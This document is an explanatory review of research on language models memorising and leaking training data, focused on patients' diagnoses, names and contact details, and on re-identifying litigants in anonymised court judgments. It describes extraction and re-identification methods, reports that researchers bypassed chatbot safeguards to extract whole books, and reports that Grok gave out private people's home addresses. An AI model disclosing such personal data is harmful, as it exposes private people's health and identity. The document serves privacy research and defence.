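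| Family relationships | 34 | 32 notes of which relative gave the medical history, 2 family traumas |
| Hospitals and staff | 9 | 5 hospital names, 3 hospital locations, 1 doctor's name |
| Treatment details | 36 | 29 laboratory findings, 7 medications |

Only about 55 of the 128 items, those on substance use, findings and medications, count as health information here. The count is not a leak rate, because the researchers chose outputs that overlapped with the records. It also doesn't show how many items the model guessed, and a guess at a patient's sex is right about half the time.

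Li and colleagues tested the model before and after fine-tuning to estimate how often it could match a record's text by guessing. Given the first 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced 30 tokens in a row in about 28 percent of cases. The model before fine-tuning did so in about 7 percent, probably because hospital notes use so many stock phrases. Given only the first 50 tokens, the rates were 2.3 percent after fine-tuning and zero before.

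Developers usually stop training when errors on new data stop falling. In this study, a related model's errors kept falling until the seventh pass through the data, but its memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. The study also found that later fine-tuning did not erase memorised text. Meditron, a medical model, reproduced mostly the same passages from clinical guidelines before and after fine-tuning, with an overlap of up to 87 percent. A company that fine-tunes a model already trained on judgments should therefore not assume that the earlier text is gone.

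### A leak or a reasonable guess

Medical models are supposed to infer illnesses from symptoms, so a correct diagnosis often doesn't mean that the model memorized a patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) gives an example. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's record in the training data mentioned it.

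Researchers tested EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next code in a patient's record instead of the next word in a text. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public hospital dataset, with each record represented as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. The data contain no names. The test assumes an attacker who knows either a patient's age or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record. The researchers removed any code directly related to the sensitive condition, then measured how well the model picked out patients with certain infectious diseases, substance abuse or mental illness. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

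The model scored between 0.55 and 0.62 when given only a patient's age, and between 0.72 and 0.75 when given 50 codes. With 50 codes, it confidently predicted mental illness for 202 patients. Of these, 72 percent had a mental illness diagnosis, but these correctly identified patients were only 11 percent of all those with one.

Some of these predictions are ordinary inference. One prompt included a very low count of CD8 immune cells, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department after falls and soon went home, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of its runs. The researchers flagged this case because they saw nothing in the prompt that pointed to alcohol. But drinking is a common cause of falls, so the prediction could also be a guess based on them.

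Tonekaboni and colleagues test whether a model has memorized a patient by changing one personal detail and keeping everything else the same. If a slight change to the patient's age makes the prediction disappear, the model had probably memorized that patient; otherwise, it was probably following a general pattern. They first tried the method on a toy model with a planted secret, where changing one digit of the prompt cut the rate at which the secret appeared from 100 percent to about 2.5 percent. They then applied it to EHRMamba2 and show results for a patient with hepatitis C and a patient with alcohol abuse. Both predictions held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern.

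The test can miss memorisation, because a model that identifies a patient by an unusual series of procedures will still do so after someone changes the patient's age. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore also prompted the model with diagnoses and procedures that occurred only once in the data. Two of these led the model to predict a sensitive condition with high probability, but the rare codes, such as dependence on sedatives, strongly suggested that condition.

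Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, doubts that attacks requiring a dozen dated laboratory results are much of a threat. Ghassemi told MIT News (*MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*) that someone with that much of a record would have little reason to attack a model for more. The same objection applies to Li and colleagues' study, where the attacker also holds part of the record. An attacker who knows only what a relative, a colleague or a billing clerk would know is more worrying.

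### Varying what the attacker knows

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of attacker in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 192 small family practices in the United States. The notes named the 26,948 patients they described and totaled about 1 billion tokens. The researchers trained the model on the full set three times. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV or an abortion.

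The weakest attacker knows a patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children. A second also knows the name, and a third knows all of this plus part of the medication list, excluding any drug that would reveal the diagnosis. A fourth knows the name, birth date, visit date, doctor and practice location, which an appointment reminder might contain. In each case the researchers had the model write a note about the patient and checked whether it disclosed the diagnosis.

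They also ran the same test on patients whose notes were not in the training data. For each diagnosis, they compared about 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it from the training data, and the same numbers from outside it, matched by age, sex and number of notes. A model that only guesses from age and sex should do equally well on patients inside and outside the training data. The last column of the table gives the difference in performance between these two groups.

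| What the attacker knows | Average score, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Advantage for patients in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Public facts, name and medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Appointment details | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a language model can reveal a named person's diagnosis from its training data. But even an attacker who had a patient's name, the public facts and the medications did almost no better on patients in the training data than on patients outside it. Common conditions were hard to recover however much the attacker knew. Depression, which nearly half of the patients had, scored only 0.58 when the attacker had appointment details.

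The scores cover only the generated notes that mentioned the condition, so they overstate the attack's reliability. The reported figures imply that an attacker with appointment details would have learned of about 58 of the 101 abortions and 31 of the 91 HIV diagnoses among the patients tested.

The attacker would also have trouble finding the patients with HIV. About half of the test patients for each diagnosis had the condition, whereas only 1 percent of patients in the training data had HIV. The model did not attribute HIV to any of the 109 test patients without it, but with so few patients tested, the false alarm rate could still be almost 3 percent. At that rate, someone who asked about every patient could get eight false positives for each true one.

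Two features of the experiment probably raised the leak rate. With each pass through the data, errors on new notes grew while errors on the training notes kept falling, which is a sign of overfitting, and the researchers reported results from after the last pass. The appointment details were also laid out like a real note's heading, unlike the facts given to the weaker attackers, so some of the jump between the third and fourth attackers may come from the format of the prompt. Someone with only a reminder e-mail would have to guess that layout.

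### Copied text that reveals nothing

When given the appointment details, the model copied something from the patient's notes in 95.9 percent of its outputs, drawing on nearly three notes on average. These figures exaggerate the harm. Ronaghi and colleagues classed 36 percent of the copied tokens as template text, such as "negative for chest pain". Of the copied passages, 45 percent appeared in more than one patient's notes, and some appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

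Template text was concentrated in the checklist of symptoms for each part of the body, where it made up about 87.5 percent of the tokens the model copied. The narrative parts of a note, such as the history of the present illness, were mostly revealing and specific to one patient. Doctors often paste such passages from one visit's note into the next. Of the passages the model copied that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5 percent appeared in several of that patient's notes, and this repetition likely helped the model memorise them.

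Software also overcounts disclosures. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each generated note disclosed the diagnosis, then had a person check 300 of its verdicts. GPT-5 missed no disclosures in that sample, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because it treated a symptom as proof of the illness. The researchers then reviewed 1,084 positive verdicts that rested on symptoms alone and reversed 890. The results above include these corrections. A test on court judgments would need similar checks, because judges describe pain and low mood in many cases where nobody has a diagnosis.

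### Names, and four countermeasures

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tried to extract patients' names instead of illnesses. They fine-tuned small models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. The names appeared only in the models' input, not in the plans they were trained to write. The attacker knew the 50 tokens before a name and, in a stronger version of the attack, also its first letter.

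These experiments mainly show how much a model can get right without having trained on the records. In one run with the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the stronger attack recovered 15 different names from the fine-tuned model and 15 from the original. Szep and colleagues then told the model that it was recovering lost data and counted any name that occurred anywhere in the summaries as a success. They got 17,725 different names from the fine-tuned model and 17,282 from the original. They interpret the large number as a sign that simpler prompts understate memorisation. But the original model had never trained on these summaries, so most of the successes are probably names that it copied from the prompt or that are common in German.

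The number of times a name appeared in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. In the experiment on European Court of Human Rights cases, by contrast, leakage rose roughly in line with repetition. The position of the names is one likely reason. Names in the headers of the discharge summaries were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. If position has a similar effect in judgments, a litigant's name in the title of a case may add less to the risk of a leak than the same name in the sentence about an illness.

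The researchers compared differential privacy with three other countermeasures. Unlearning trains the finished model to give certain names a lower probability, and regularisation does something similar during fine-tuning. Preference training (DPO) rewards the model for producing a masked version of a passage instead of the original. The table shows averages over several runs of the 1-billion-parameter model and omits regularisation, which the researchers tested in a single run.

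| Countermeasure | Correct names, stronger attack | Different names among these | Names from anywhere in the summaries, basic attack | Quality of follow-up plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 14 | 1,562 | 0.72 |
| Differential privacy | 27 | 13 | 327 | 0.70 |
| Unlearning | 29 | 14 | 1,631 | 0.70 |
| Preference training | 31 | 13 | 1,343 | 0.72 |

The best methods cut the number of correct names by about 40 percent, but the number of different names hardly changed, so the attack still exposed almost as many people. Regularisation made the leakage worse, and the model produced thousands of correct names in the stronger attack. The ranking of the methods also depended on model size. With 8 billion parameters, preference training reduced the number of names that matched any part of the summaries from 5,469 to 18, while differential privacy reduced it to 1,177.

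Szep and colleagues add that differential privacy protects the person who contributed a record, but not everyone the record describes. A litigant whose illness appears in several judgments would therefore have weaker protection, as people named in many paragraphs do.

### How much applies to court text

Court judgments differ from medical records in ways that should make leaks easier. American judgments name the litigants, while the hospital collections used in the early tests contained no real names. Judgments are also mostly narrative, where Ronaghi and colleagues found the most revealing copied passages. Websites and later courts copy judgments widely, much as doctors paste old notes into new ones. But a regular patient supplies more text than most litigants. The patients in the Ronaghi study had 14 notes each on average, while many litigants appear in a single judgment.

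The attacker's prior knowledge may matter most. The details that worked in the medical experiment are private or known to few people, but their legal equivalents are on a public docket. Anyone can look up the parties, the judge, the court and the filing date, and could write a prompt that lays them out like the heading of a judgment. If a court had decided the claim of Orla Venn, the fictional bus driver with epilepsy, a stranger could write that prompt in a minute. The model would reveal little new if the stranger could read the judgment. It would reveal more in Social Security appeals if a developer had trained it on the medical files in those cases.

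The strongest reason to expect fewer leaks is the small share of court text in general training data. The model trained on family practice notes had only those notes in its last stage of training, in three passes. The same billion tokens would make up less than 0.01 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Li and colleagues similarly found that models with continued training on medical text reproduced 10 to 20 percent of passages from some of those collections, compared with about 0.1 percent in earlier work on general models. They attribute the gap mainly to how uniform medical text is. Some corpora do contain a larger share of court text, though, such as The Pile, where it makes up 6 percent.

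Like the experiments on court judgments, the medical results apply best to a model trained repeatedly on one collection of cases. For a general chatbot, they show only that this kind of leak is possible. A similar test on judgments would have to match its comparison group by type of claim as well as by age and sex, because a model can guess that almost anyone who sues over a fall has an injury.

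## Extraction tests on released general-purpose models

Outsiders rarely know what text a released chatbot was trained on, so they have difficulty telling a leak from a lucky guess. Researchers have still extracted thousands of memorised passages, some containing private people's names, addresses and phone numbers, from models trained on web-scale data. They have had less success extracting details about a chosen person. Models asked about particular court cases have often invented the answer.

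### Recovering text from GPT-2

Early extraction attacks worked only on small models, or needed an attacker who already knew part of the secret information. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked a larger model, GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit.

The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each with the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A third of the samples started from an empty prompt, which kept producing the same few texts, such as the user guidelines of a streaming site. For another third, they flattened the model's probabilities over the first 20 tokens to vary how the samples began. The last third began with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages, and this method found the most memorised text.

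Most samples were new text, so the researchers had to sort out the memorised ones. Picking the samples that GPT-2 found most probable worked badly, because the model also gives a high probability to repetitive text such as "I love you. I love you." Of 100 empty-prompt samples picked this way, only 9 were memorised. It worked better to look for text that GPT-2 found easy to predict but another program did not. One such program was zlib, which compresses files:

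suspicion = size of the text after compression ÷ log of GPT-2's perplexity on it

With this score, 59 of the 100 were memorised. Comparing GPT-2 with a smaller version found fewer memorised passages overall but more rare ones, such as random strings of characters. This is probably the better way to look for a diagnosis that appears in a single judgment.

The researchers checked 1,800 samples by searching the web, and OpenAI then compared them with the training data. This confirmed that 604, about a third, came from that data. Not counting news stories, 46 of these contained a person's name. Contact details appeared in 32, half for businesses and half for private individuals, and one sample gave a person's full name, address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number. None of the categories the researchers used to sort the passages covers medical details or court records.

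GPT-2 reproduced some text that appeared in only one training document, including the usernames of six people in an online chat. But repetition within a document mattered a great deal. In a test on web addresses listed many times on one page, the largest model reproduced every address that appeared at least 33 times and missed those that the researchers list as appearing 17 times or fewer. Those addresses contain random characters, so they are harder for a model to memorize than the name of an illness. GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the web pages it came from.

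### Larger searches and ChatGPT

Checking samples by hand had kept the GPT-2 count low. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the check in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models with public training data, and counted a stretch of output as memorised if it matched at least 50 consecutive tokens in the corpus. Depending on the model, between 0.16 and 1.4 percent of the output was memorised, and it contained between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised 50-token sequences. The attack was essentially the one used on GPT-2, and most of the increase came from being able to detect memorised text automatically.

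Nasr and colleagues combined four public collections into 9 terabytes of text to stand in for the training data of models whose developers had not released it. The memorised share of the models' output ranged from 0.03 percent for a small OPT model to 0.85 percent for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 built to follow instructions rather than hold conversations.

ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, seemed much safer when given ordinary prompts, with only 0.02 percent of its output matching the substitute collection. The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce memorised text about 150 times as often. For $200 in usage fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to address the problem before publishing.

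Of the ChatGPT outputs checked for personal details, 16.9 percent contained memorised ones, such as phone numbers, e-mail addresses, home addresses and birthdays. This rate applies to outputs produced by the attack, not to ordinary use. When an output contained something that looked like a personal detail, it was real 85.8 percent of the time. Personal details therefore seem much more reliable when a model recites web pages than when it answers questions about a person. But the attacker cannot control whose details come out, and the check did not cover diagnoses.

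### Books and news articles from newer chatbots

Later commercial models still reproduce training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbot models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more if it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 percent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, even though the researchers did not try to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8 percent of the novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4 percent.

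This suggests that a chatbot's refusals can hide memorised text without removing it. It also shows that the amount recovered depends heavily on the text, because most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. The web has many copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it, but almost none of an ordinary injury judgment.

News coverage may be a more likely source of leaks. Arvin mentions a *New York Times* demonstration that ChatGPT could reproduce more than 100 of its articles. If the case of Orla Venn, the fictional bus driver with epilepsy, had made the news, a model could have learned her diagnosis from a widely copied story even if the judgment were anonymised.

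### Asking about one person

An employer who wants to know about Venn needs an attack that extracts her details rather than 10,000 random passages. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of targeted attack with e-mail addresses from the Enron collection. Its main target was GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI trained on The Pile, which includes the Enron e-mails.

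The 3,333 people in the usual test set shared only 404 e-mail domains, so an attacker who had seen some of the addresses could guess the endings of others. Nakka and colleagues therefore kept one person per domain and tested 308 people. They also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-J with two passes through the Enron e-mails.

The table gives the percentage of addresses that the attacker recovered. In the columns for repeated queries, an address counts as recovered if it came up at least once in 256 attempts, or 440 in the second row.

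| What the attacker has | Pretrained, one query | Pretrained, repeated queries | Fine-tuned, one query | Fine-tuned, repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 2.6 | 14.0 | 20.8 | 58.1 |
| The name, and other people's names and addresses | 8.1 | 23.4 | 27.9 | 60.4 |
| The name, and the text before someone else's address | 8.8 | 26.0 | 29.9 | 58.4 |
| The exact text before this person's address | 15.6 | 34 or 39 | 49.6 | 73.1 |

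The paper gives two different figures for one entry in the last row. Repeated queries helped most when the attacker had only a name, raising the rate about fivefold. Fine-tuning raised it even more. Results on Pythia, a similar open model, were much the same.

These figures are less informative about diagnoses. As Nakka and colleagues point out, the attacker still has to work out which of the several hundred answers is right, and a diagnosis is harder to check than an e-mail address. The scoring rule would also be nearly useless for illnesses, since 256 different guesses would cover almost every common condition.

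An attacker may not need a person's name. *PII-Scope* targeted people one at a time, but *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J 5,000 times with an e-mail header in which every field was blank. On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron e-mails. The researchers counted only addresses they found in the training data, because a model asked to write an e-mail address will nearly always produce something that looks like one. A blank heading in the style of a court judgment might similarly get a model to produce litigants' names.

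### Ordinary people and commercial models

Enron's staff and their contacts are unusual because researchers have copied and studied their e-mails for years. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) looked at ordinary people instead in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* They built a tool that scores how strongly a model associates a name with a detail, partly by comparing a sentence about the named person with the same sentence about "this person". In tests on eight models, the scores clearly separated famous people from invented ones.

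They then used the tool with 303 residents of the European Union. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11 of 50 kinds of detail right at least 60 percent of the time. Their examples are gender, hair and eye colour, languages and sexual orientation, none of which is an illness. Most of these are easy to guess from a name. A model that always answers "heterosexual" will usually be right, and a Swedish name makes blue eyes more likely. Staufer and Morehouse note that GPT-4o also did well on less common traits, including blue eyes, but it may have guessed these from where a name comes from. Venn's name gives no clue to epilepsy, so the same method would test memorisation better if researchers used it to ask about rare illnesses.

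Chatbots can also reveal correct details about private people that may not come from training. Sherman (2026), a scholar at the privacy group EPIC, describes a test in which writers at the technology blog Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them. Sherman says the addresses could have come from several sources, such as old personal websites or social media pages. If Grok found them through a live web search, they did not leak from the model's parameters. The test matters here mainly because Grok so readily gave out strangers' private details in response to a simple request.

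### Invented court cases

Tests of what models can recall about US cases give a rough idea of how much of an ordinary judgment they retain. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked four models, all now old, about randomly chosen federal cases, with questions ranging from whether a case existed to what the court had decided. ChatGPT 4, the best of the four, gave false answers 58 percent of the time, and Meta's Llama 2 did so 88 percent of the time.

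The models did better on newer cases, better-known cases and those from more prominent courts. This is somewhat reassuring for Venn, but less so for litigants in famous cases. A model that cannot identify the winner of an obscure case probably has not retained a sentence about the claimant's medication either.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested newer models on a different task, writing legal documents. They gave 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations against CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial legal database. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference number. About 25 percent of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o model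 in 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1.

These rates are much lower than those in *Large Legal Fictions*, partly because the models chose which cases to cite. A correct citation joins the parties' names to a volume and page number, which nobody could guess. If the models wrote these documents without a search tool, they had memorised thousands of such pairs. Newer models also cited less famous cases. Later courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for one of the GPT-4o models.

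So chatbots can probably store names from court cases together with arbitrary facts about them, at least when other documents repeat both. Each later judgment that cites a case repeats its name and number, but few repeat the claimant's medical history. Liu and colleagues also checked 300 older answers from the *Large Legal Fictions* data, in which models had tried to state a case's main ruling from its reference number and year. Only 42 were correct. These answers may not be typical, but they suggest that a model can retain a case's label without retaining its contents.

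### How invention affects the people in the cases

Made-up diagnoses make true leaks harder to recognise and can attach a false illness to a real person. Suppose someone asks a model about the health of 1,000 litigants. The model has memorised the right diagnosis for 10 of them and always gives it. For the other 990, it gives either no diagnosis or a made-up one. The numbers below are illustrative and ignore made-up diagnoses that happen to be right.

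| How often the model makes up an illness when it has none memorised | True answers | False answers | Chance that any one answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 | 495 | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 | 99 | 9 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 | 10 | 50 percent |

In general, if m is the share of litigants whose diagnosis the model has memorised and g is the share of the rest for whom it invents one, then:

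chance that an answer is true = m ÷ (m + (1 − m) × g)

A model that invents fewer diagnoses does much less damage to people with no memorised diagnosis, but each real leak becomes more believable. Reducing invention without also reducing memorisation would increase the harm from the leaks that remain. Fewer inventions would still be better, because in the first row almost 500 people get a false medical history.

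Users can't easily tell true answers from false ones. Dahl and colleagues found that a model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so asking whether it is sure doesn't help much. They also got false answers with the randomness in the model's output turned off. At that setting, a model repeats its false answer when asked the same question again, so consistency isn't proof. The models often accepted false assumptions in a question. Asking which illness Venn's lawsuit revealed could therefore lead a model to name one even if the judgment mentioned none.

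Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models may produce inaccurate details when a prompt gives little to distinguish one person from another. People who share a name with a litigant could therefore be at risk. A model might also mix up people who appear in the training data. Carlini and colleagues found one GPT-2 sample that contained a real report of a woman's murder in 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. Another sample began with the memorised biography of a pornography producer, then described a fashion model as a pornographic actress. A model could similarly attribute Venn's epilepsy to her doctor or the judge.

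Invented answers can also look official. Liu and colleagues found a false citation that pairs a made-up case name with the real reference number of a different case. A chatbot could likewise attach a real case's number to a false diagnosis, and an employer without access to a legal database might not notice. Software cannot yet check citations reliably. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and had it look for errors they had planted in legal briefs. It caught 84.4 percent of them, but its overall score implies that more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

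Even lawyers, who risk penalties for false citations, often fail to check AI output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving material invented by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also cites an evaluation in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering gave invented information on 17 to 33 percent of queries. People who use a chatbot to look up a job applicant have less to lose from a mistake. Some people have complained to regulators about false claims that chatbots made about them.

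### What a failed attack leaves open

If a commercial chatbot replies that it has no information about Venn, an outsider usually can't tell which of at least three reasons applies. The model may not have been trained on her judgment, it may have been trained on the judgment but retained nothing, or it may have memorised her epilepsy and refused to disclose it.

A substitute for the undisclosed corpus solves only part of this problem. Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for text from 494 ChatGPT outputs and found memorised text in 150, but their 9-terabyte collection had matched only 70 of those. A match on the web also doesn't prove that the developer trained on that page.

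Nasr and colleagues also showed that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. They took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already recited in response to their unusual prompt, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5 percent exactly and another 4 percent almost exactly. The less conversational version of GPT-3.5 completed 75 percent of the same passages. Both models had memorised the text, but training ChatGPT to behave as an assistant had mostly hidden it. An ordinary privacy test of ChatGPT would have missed more than 90 percent of these passages.

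The prompt matters even without such training. Carlini and colleagues found 273 passages by prompting GPT-2 with a few words from the web. They could not reliably reproduce any of them by using the same few words again, but nearly all reappeared when they supplied everything that came before the passage. A model's failure to answer a single question about Venn therefore shows very little.

No published study appears to have tried to extract litigants' health facts from a general-purpose model. The closest work is an experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues on patients' notes. When the attacker had only public facts about the patient, 4.8 percent of each generated note was copied word for word. That share rose to 85.6 percent when the attacker also had the appointment details, the reason for the visit and the history of the illness. For court records, the important test is one where the attacker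 knows little more than a name and perhaps the title of a lawsuit.

Ethical concerns may partly explain the gap. Carlini and colleagues deliberately avoided attacks on chosen individuals, masked the personal details they printed, and got permission from the person whose contact details they used as an example. Researchers studying litigants would have to search for real people's illnesses and then confirm them. They could reduce the harm by choosing litigants who died long ago, since public collections of US judgments go back centuries. GPT-J and Pythia would be convenient starting points because both trained on The Pile, which includes court opinions. The results would not carry over directly to today's much larger commercial models, but they would be the first measurements of how much health information about litigants a model leaks.

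## Re-identifying people in anonymised judgments

A model trained only on the German version of the judgment about Orla Venn, the invented bus driver with epilepsy, would have no name to reveal. But a reader or a model might still identify her from the remaining facts.

### How ordinary facts single out one person

Each fact left in a judgment shrinks the group of people the judgment could describe. Suppose Venn's judgment shows that she lives in a city of 500,000. If one resident in 500 drives a bus, that leaves 1,000 people, and if one driver in 150 has epilepsy, that leaves about seven. Three or four of them are women, and probably only one fell at work and sued her employer that year. These proportions are illustrative, and the real group would be smaller because licensing rules keep many people with epilepsy from driving buses.

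An attacker who has narrowed the group to one person still needs a source that connects the same facts to a name, such as a local news story about the fall. According to *Anonymität in Gefahr*, Nyffenegger's slides on Swiss court rulings, a language model can succeed only if the press covered the case in enough detail and the ruling contains something distinctive to match, such as a medical term or the length of the sentence imposed. The model must also be able to connect the ruling to the coverage.

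A model can recall the news story from its training data or find it through a live web search. Even when it relies on recall, the training text that matters is the news story, so removing every court record from the training data would not prevent this kind of identification.

Masking the names and dates in a judgment often leaves other details that someone could search for. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) includes a masked judgment of the European Court of Human Rights that a language model had reworded. The reworded text still shows that the applicant's lawyer was based in Lublin and that the complaint concerned Poland's "dangerous detainee" regime. Someone could search for both details in the court's public database, which names applicants.

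### What law students found in half an hour

For *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions* (2023), Deuber, Keuchen and Christin paid 54 law students to identify the masked details in 50 German judgments. The students had a web browser and up to 35 minutes per judgment. The researchers had no access to the original judgments, so they counted only answers they could confirm from public sources. By that count, the students recovered 120 of the 484 masked details, about a quarter.

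Several students worked on each judgment, so the table counts attempts.

| Masked detail | Attempts | Confirmed | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a person | 357 | 63 | 18 |
| Name of a company or other organisation | 242 | 47 | 19 |
| City | 155 | 53 | 34 |
| Street | 55 | 16 | 29 |
| Country | 15 | 10 | 67 |
| Court, youth welfare office or other authority | 54 | 24 | 44 |
| Web address | 72 | 24 | 33 |
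| Date | 27 | 7 | 26 |
| Account number, licence plate or other ID | 36 | 4 | 11 |
| Other | 34 | 14 | 41 |

The students chose which details to attack, so these rates are probably higher than for details picked at random. The people's names also include those of lawyers and expert witnesses, who often advertise online. When a judgment had replaced a party's name with a role such as "the claimant", the students succeeded 14 percent of the time. The rate for litigants alone may be closer to that figure, although some of those parties were companies.

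Initials were much weaker protection. Where a court had shortened a name or place to its real initials, 42 percent of attempts succeeded. If a judgment mentions "City B" and the court's district has only one city beginning with B, readers can identify the city. Some German courts have still dismissed complaints about poor anonymisation, reasoning that initials are enough.

In about half of the arguments that confirmed an answer, the decisive clue was an unmasked fact that fitted only one person or thing. Deuber and colleagues give the example of an unnamed athlete who came fifth at a particular tournament. News sites made up 23 percent of the sources students cited, and the web pages of the people and organisations involved another 21 percent. Other court decisions also helped, because lower and higher courts sometimes masked the same case differently. An injured worker could be anonymous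 in a tribunal's decision but named in the appeal judgment, since courts like New Brunswick's require appellants to be named.

Each attack took 33 minutes on average and cost about €7. Under European law, information is anonymous only if identifying someone would take unreasonable effort. Deuber and colleagues argue that their students' effort was close to the minimum, so the details the students recovered were not legally anonymous. The researchers advise courts to use roles instead of initials, to mask a case the same way at every court level, and to have a colleague try a quick attack before publication.

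The experiment left out labour and social courts, which handle many disputes about work and benefits. Their judgments may be harder to match to people because benefits claims rarely make the news. They also contain more medical detail than most judgments, and the experiment did not measure how that affects re-identification.

### The Swiss test of 2023

Swiss researchers had already shown that software could undo some anonymisation without a language model. Kettiger (2022), in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*, describes a 2019 study in which Vokinger and Mühlematter identified the drug companies and medicines involved in 84 percent of the drug-price lawsuits they examined. Swissinfo's headline, *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, greatly overstated this result, which concerned companies and their products, not patients.

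In *Anonymity at Risk*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could name people in anonymised rulings. They used 7,673 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2019, and the court checked the answers because only it knew who the people were. The models identified one person across all the rulings. The two models that did so were small and trained on legal text. Most of the other guesses were blanks, single letters or words copied from the ruling.

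The same paper reports much better results on Wikipedia. The researchers took 10,000 biographies, reworded them, replaced each person's name with a blank and gave the models the first 1,000 characters. A model could make five guesses, and it succeeded if any guess shared any part of the name, so "Max Orwell" would count for "George Orwell". GPT-4 scored 0.71 on this measure and GPT-3.5 scored 0.52. A stricter score gave more weight to the surname:

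score = 0.35 × (share with any part of the name right) + 0.65 × (share with the surname right)

On this score, GPT-4 got 0.65 and GPT-3.5 got 0.46.

Wikipedia is a much easier test than Swiss court rulings. Its subjects are well known, the opening of a biography gives the main facts of a life, and the models had very likely trained on the original pages. A person in a Swiss ruling might appear in only a handful of news stories, each with different details.

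So the researchers also matched seven rulings to news coverage by hand. No model could name anyone in them from memory. The researchers then stored about 1,700 news articles in a database, used software to find the passages most similar to each ruling, and gave those passages to GPT-4. It got at least part of the name right in five of the seven cases, including the full name in one.

Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was "minimal" in the vast majority of cases for now. They warned that stronger models with search tools could change this, and urged courts to repeat such tests regularly. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the low risk two years later.

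Even in 2023, there was little evidence about strong models. The researchers ran GPT-4 on only 50 of the 7,673 rulings, and each time it replied that the person was not in the text. They thought this might reflect OpenAI's privacy training, so the replies do not rule out that GPT-4 had memorised information about these people.

### What models recover without a search

In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) compared what models could recover from memory with what they could recover using documents. They used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had masked names, dates, places and similar details by hand. Models filled in each blank first with no documents, then with general material such as case summaries, and finally with the original judgments. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through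 Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), they repeated the tests with general material and with the original judgments, using a newer model that reasons before it answers. The table gives the percentage of details recovered exactly.

| What the model could consult | First study: names and other direct identifiers | First study: all masked details | Follow-up: direct identifiers | Follow-up: all masked details |
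|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.8 | not tested | not tested |
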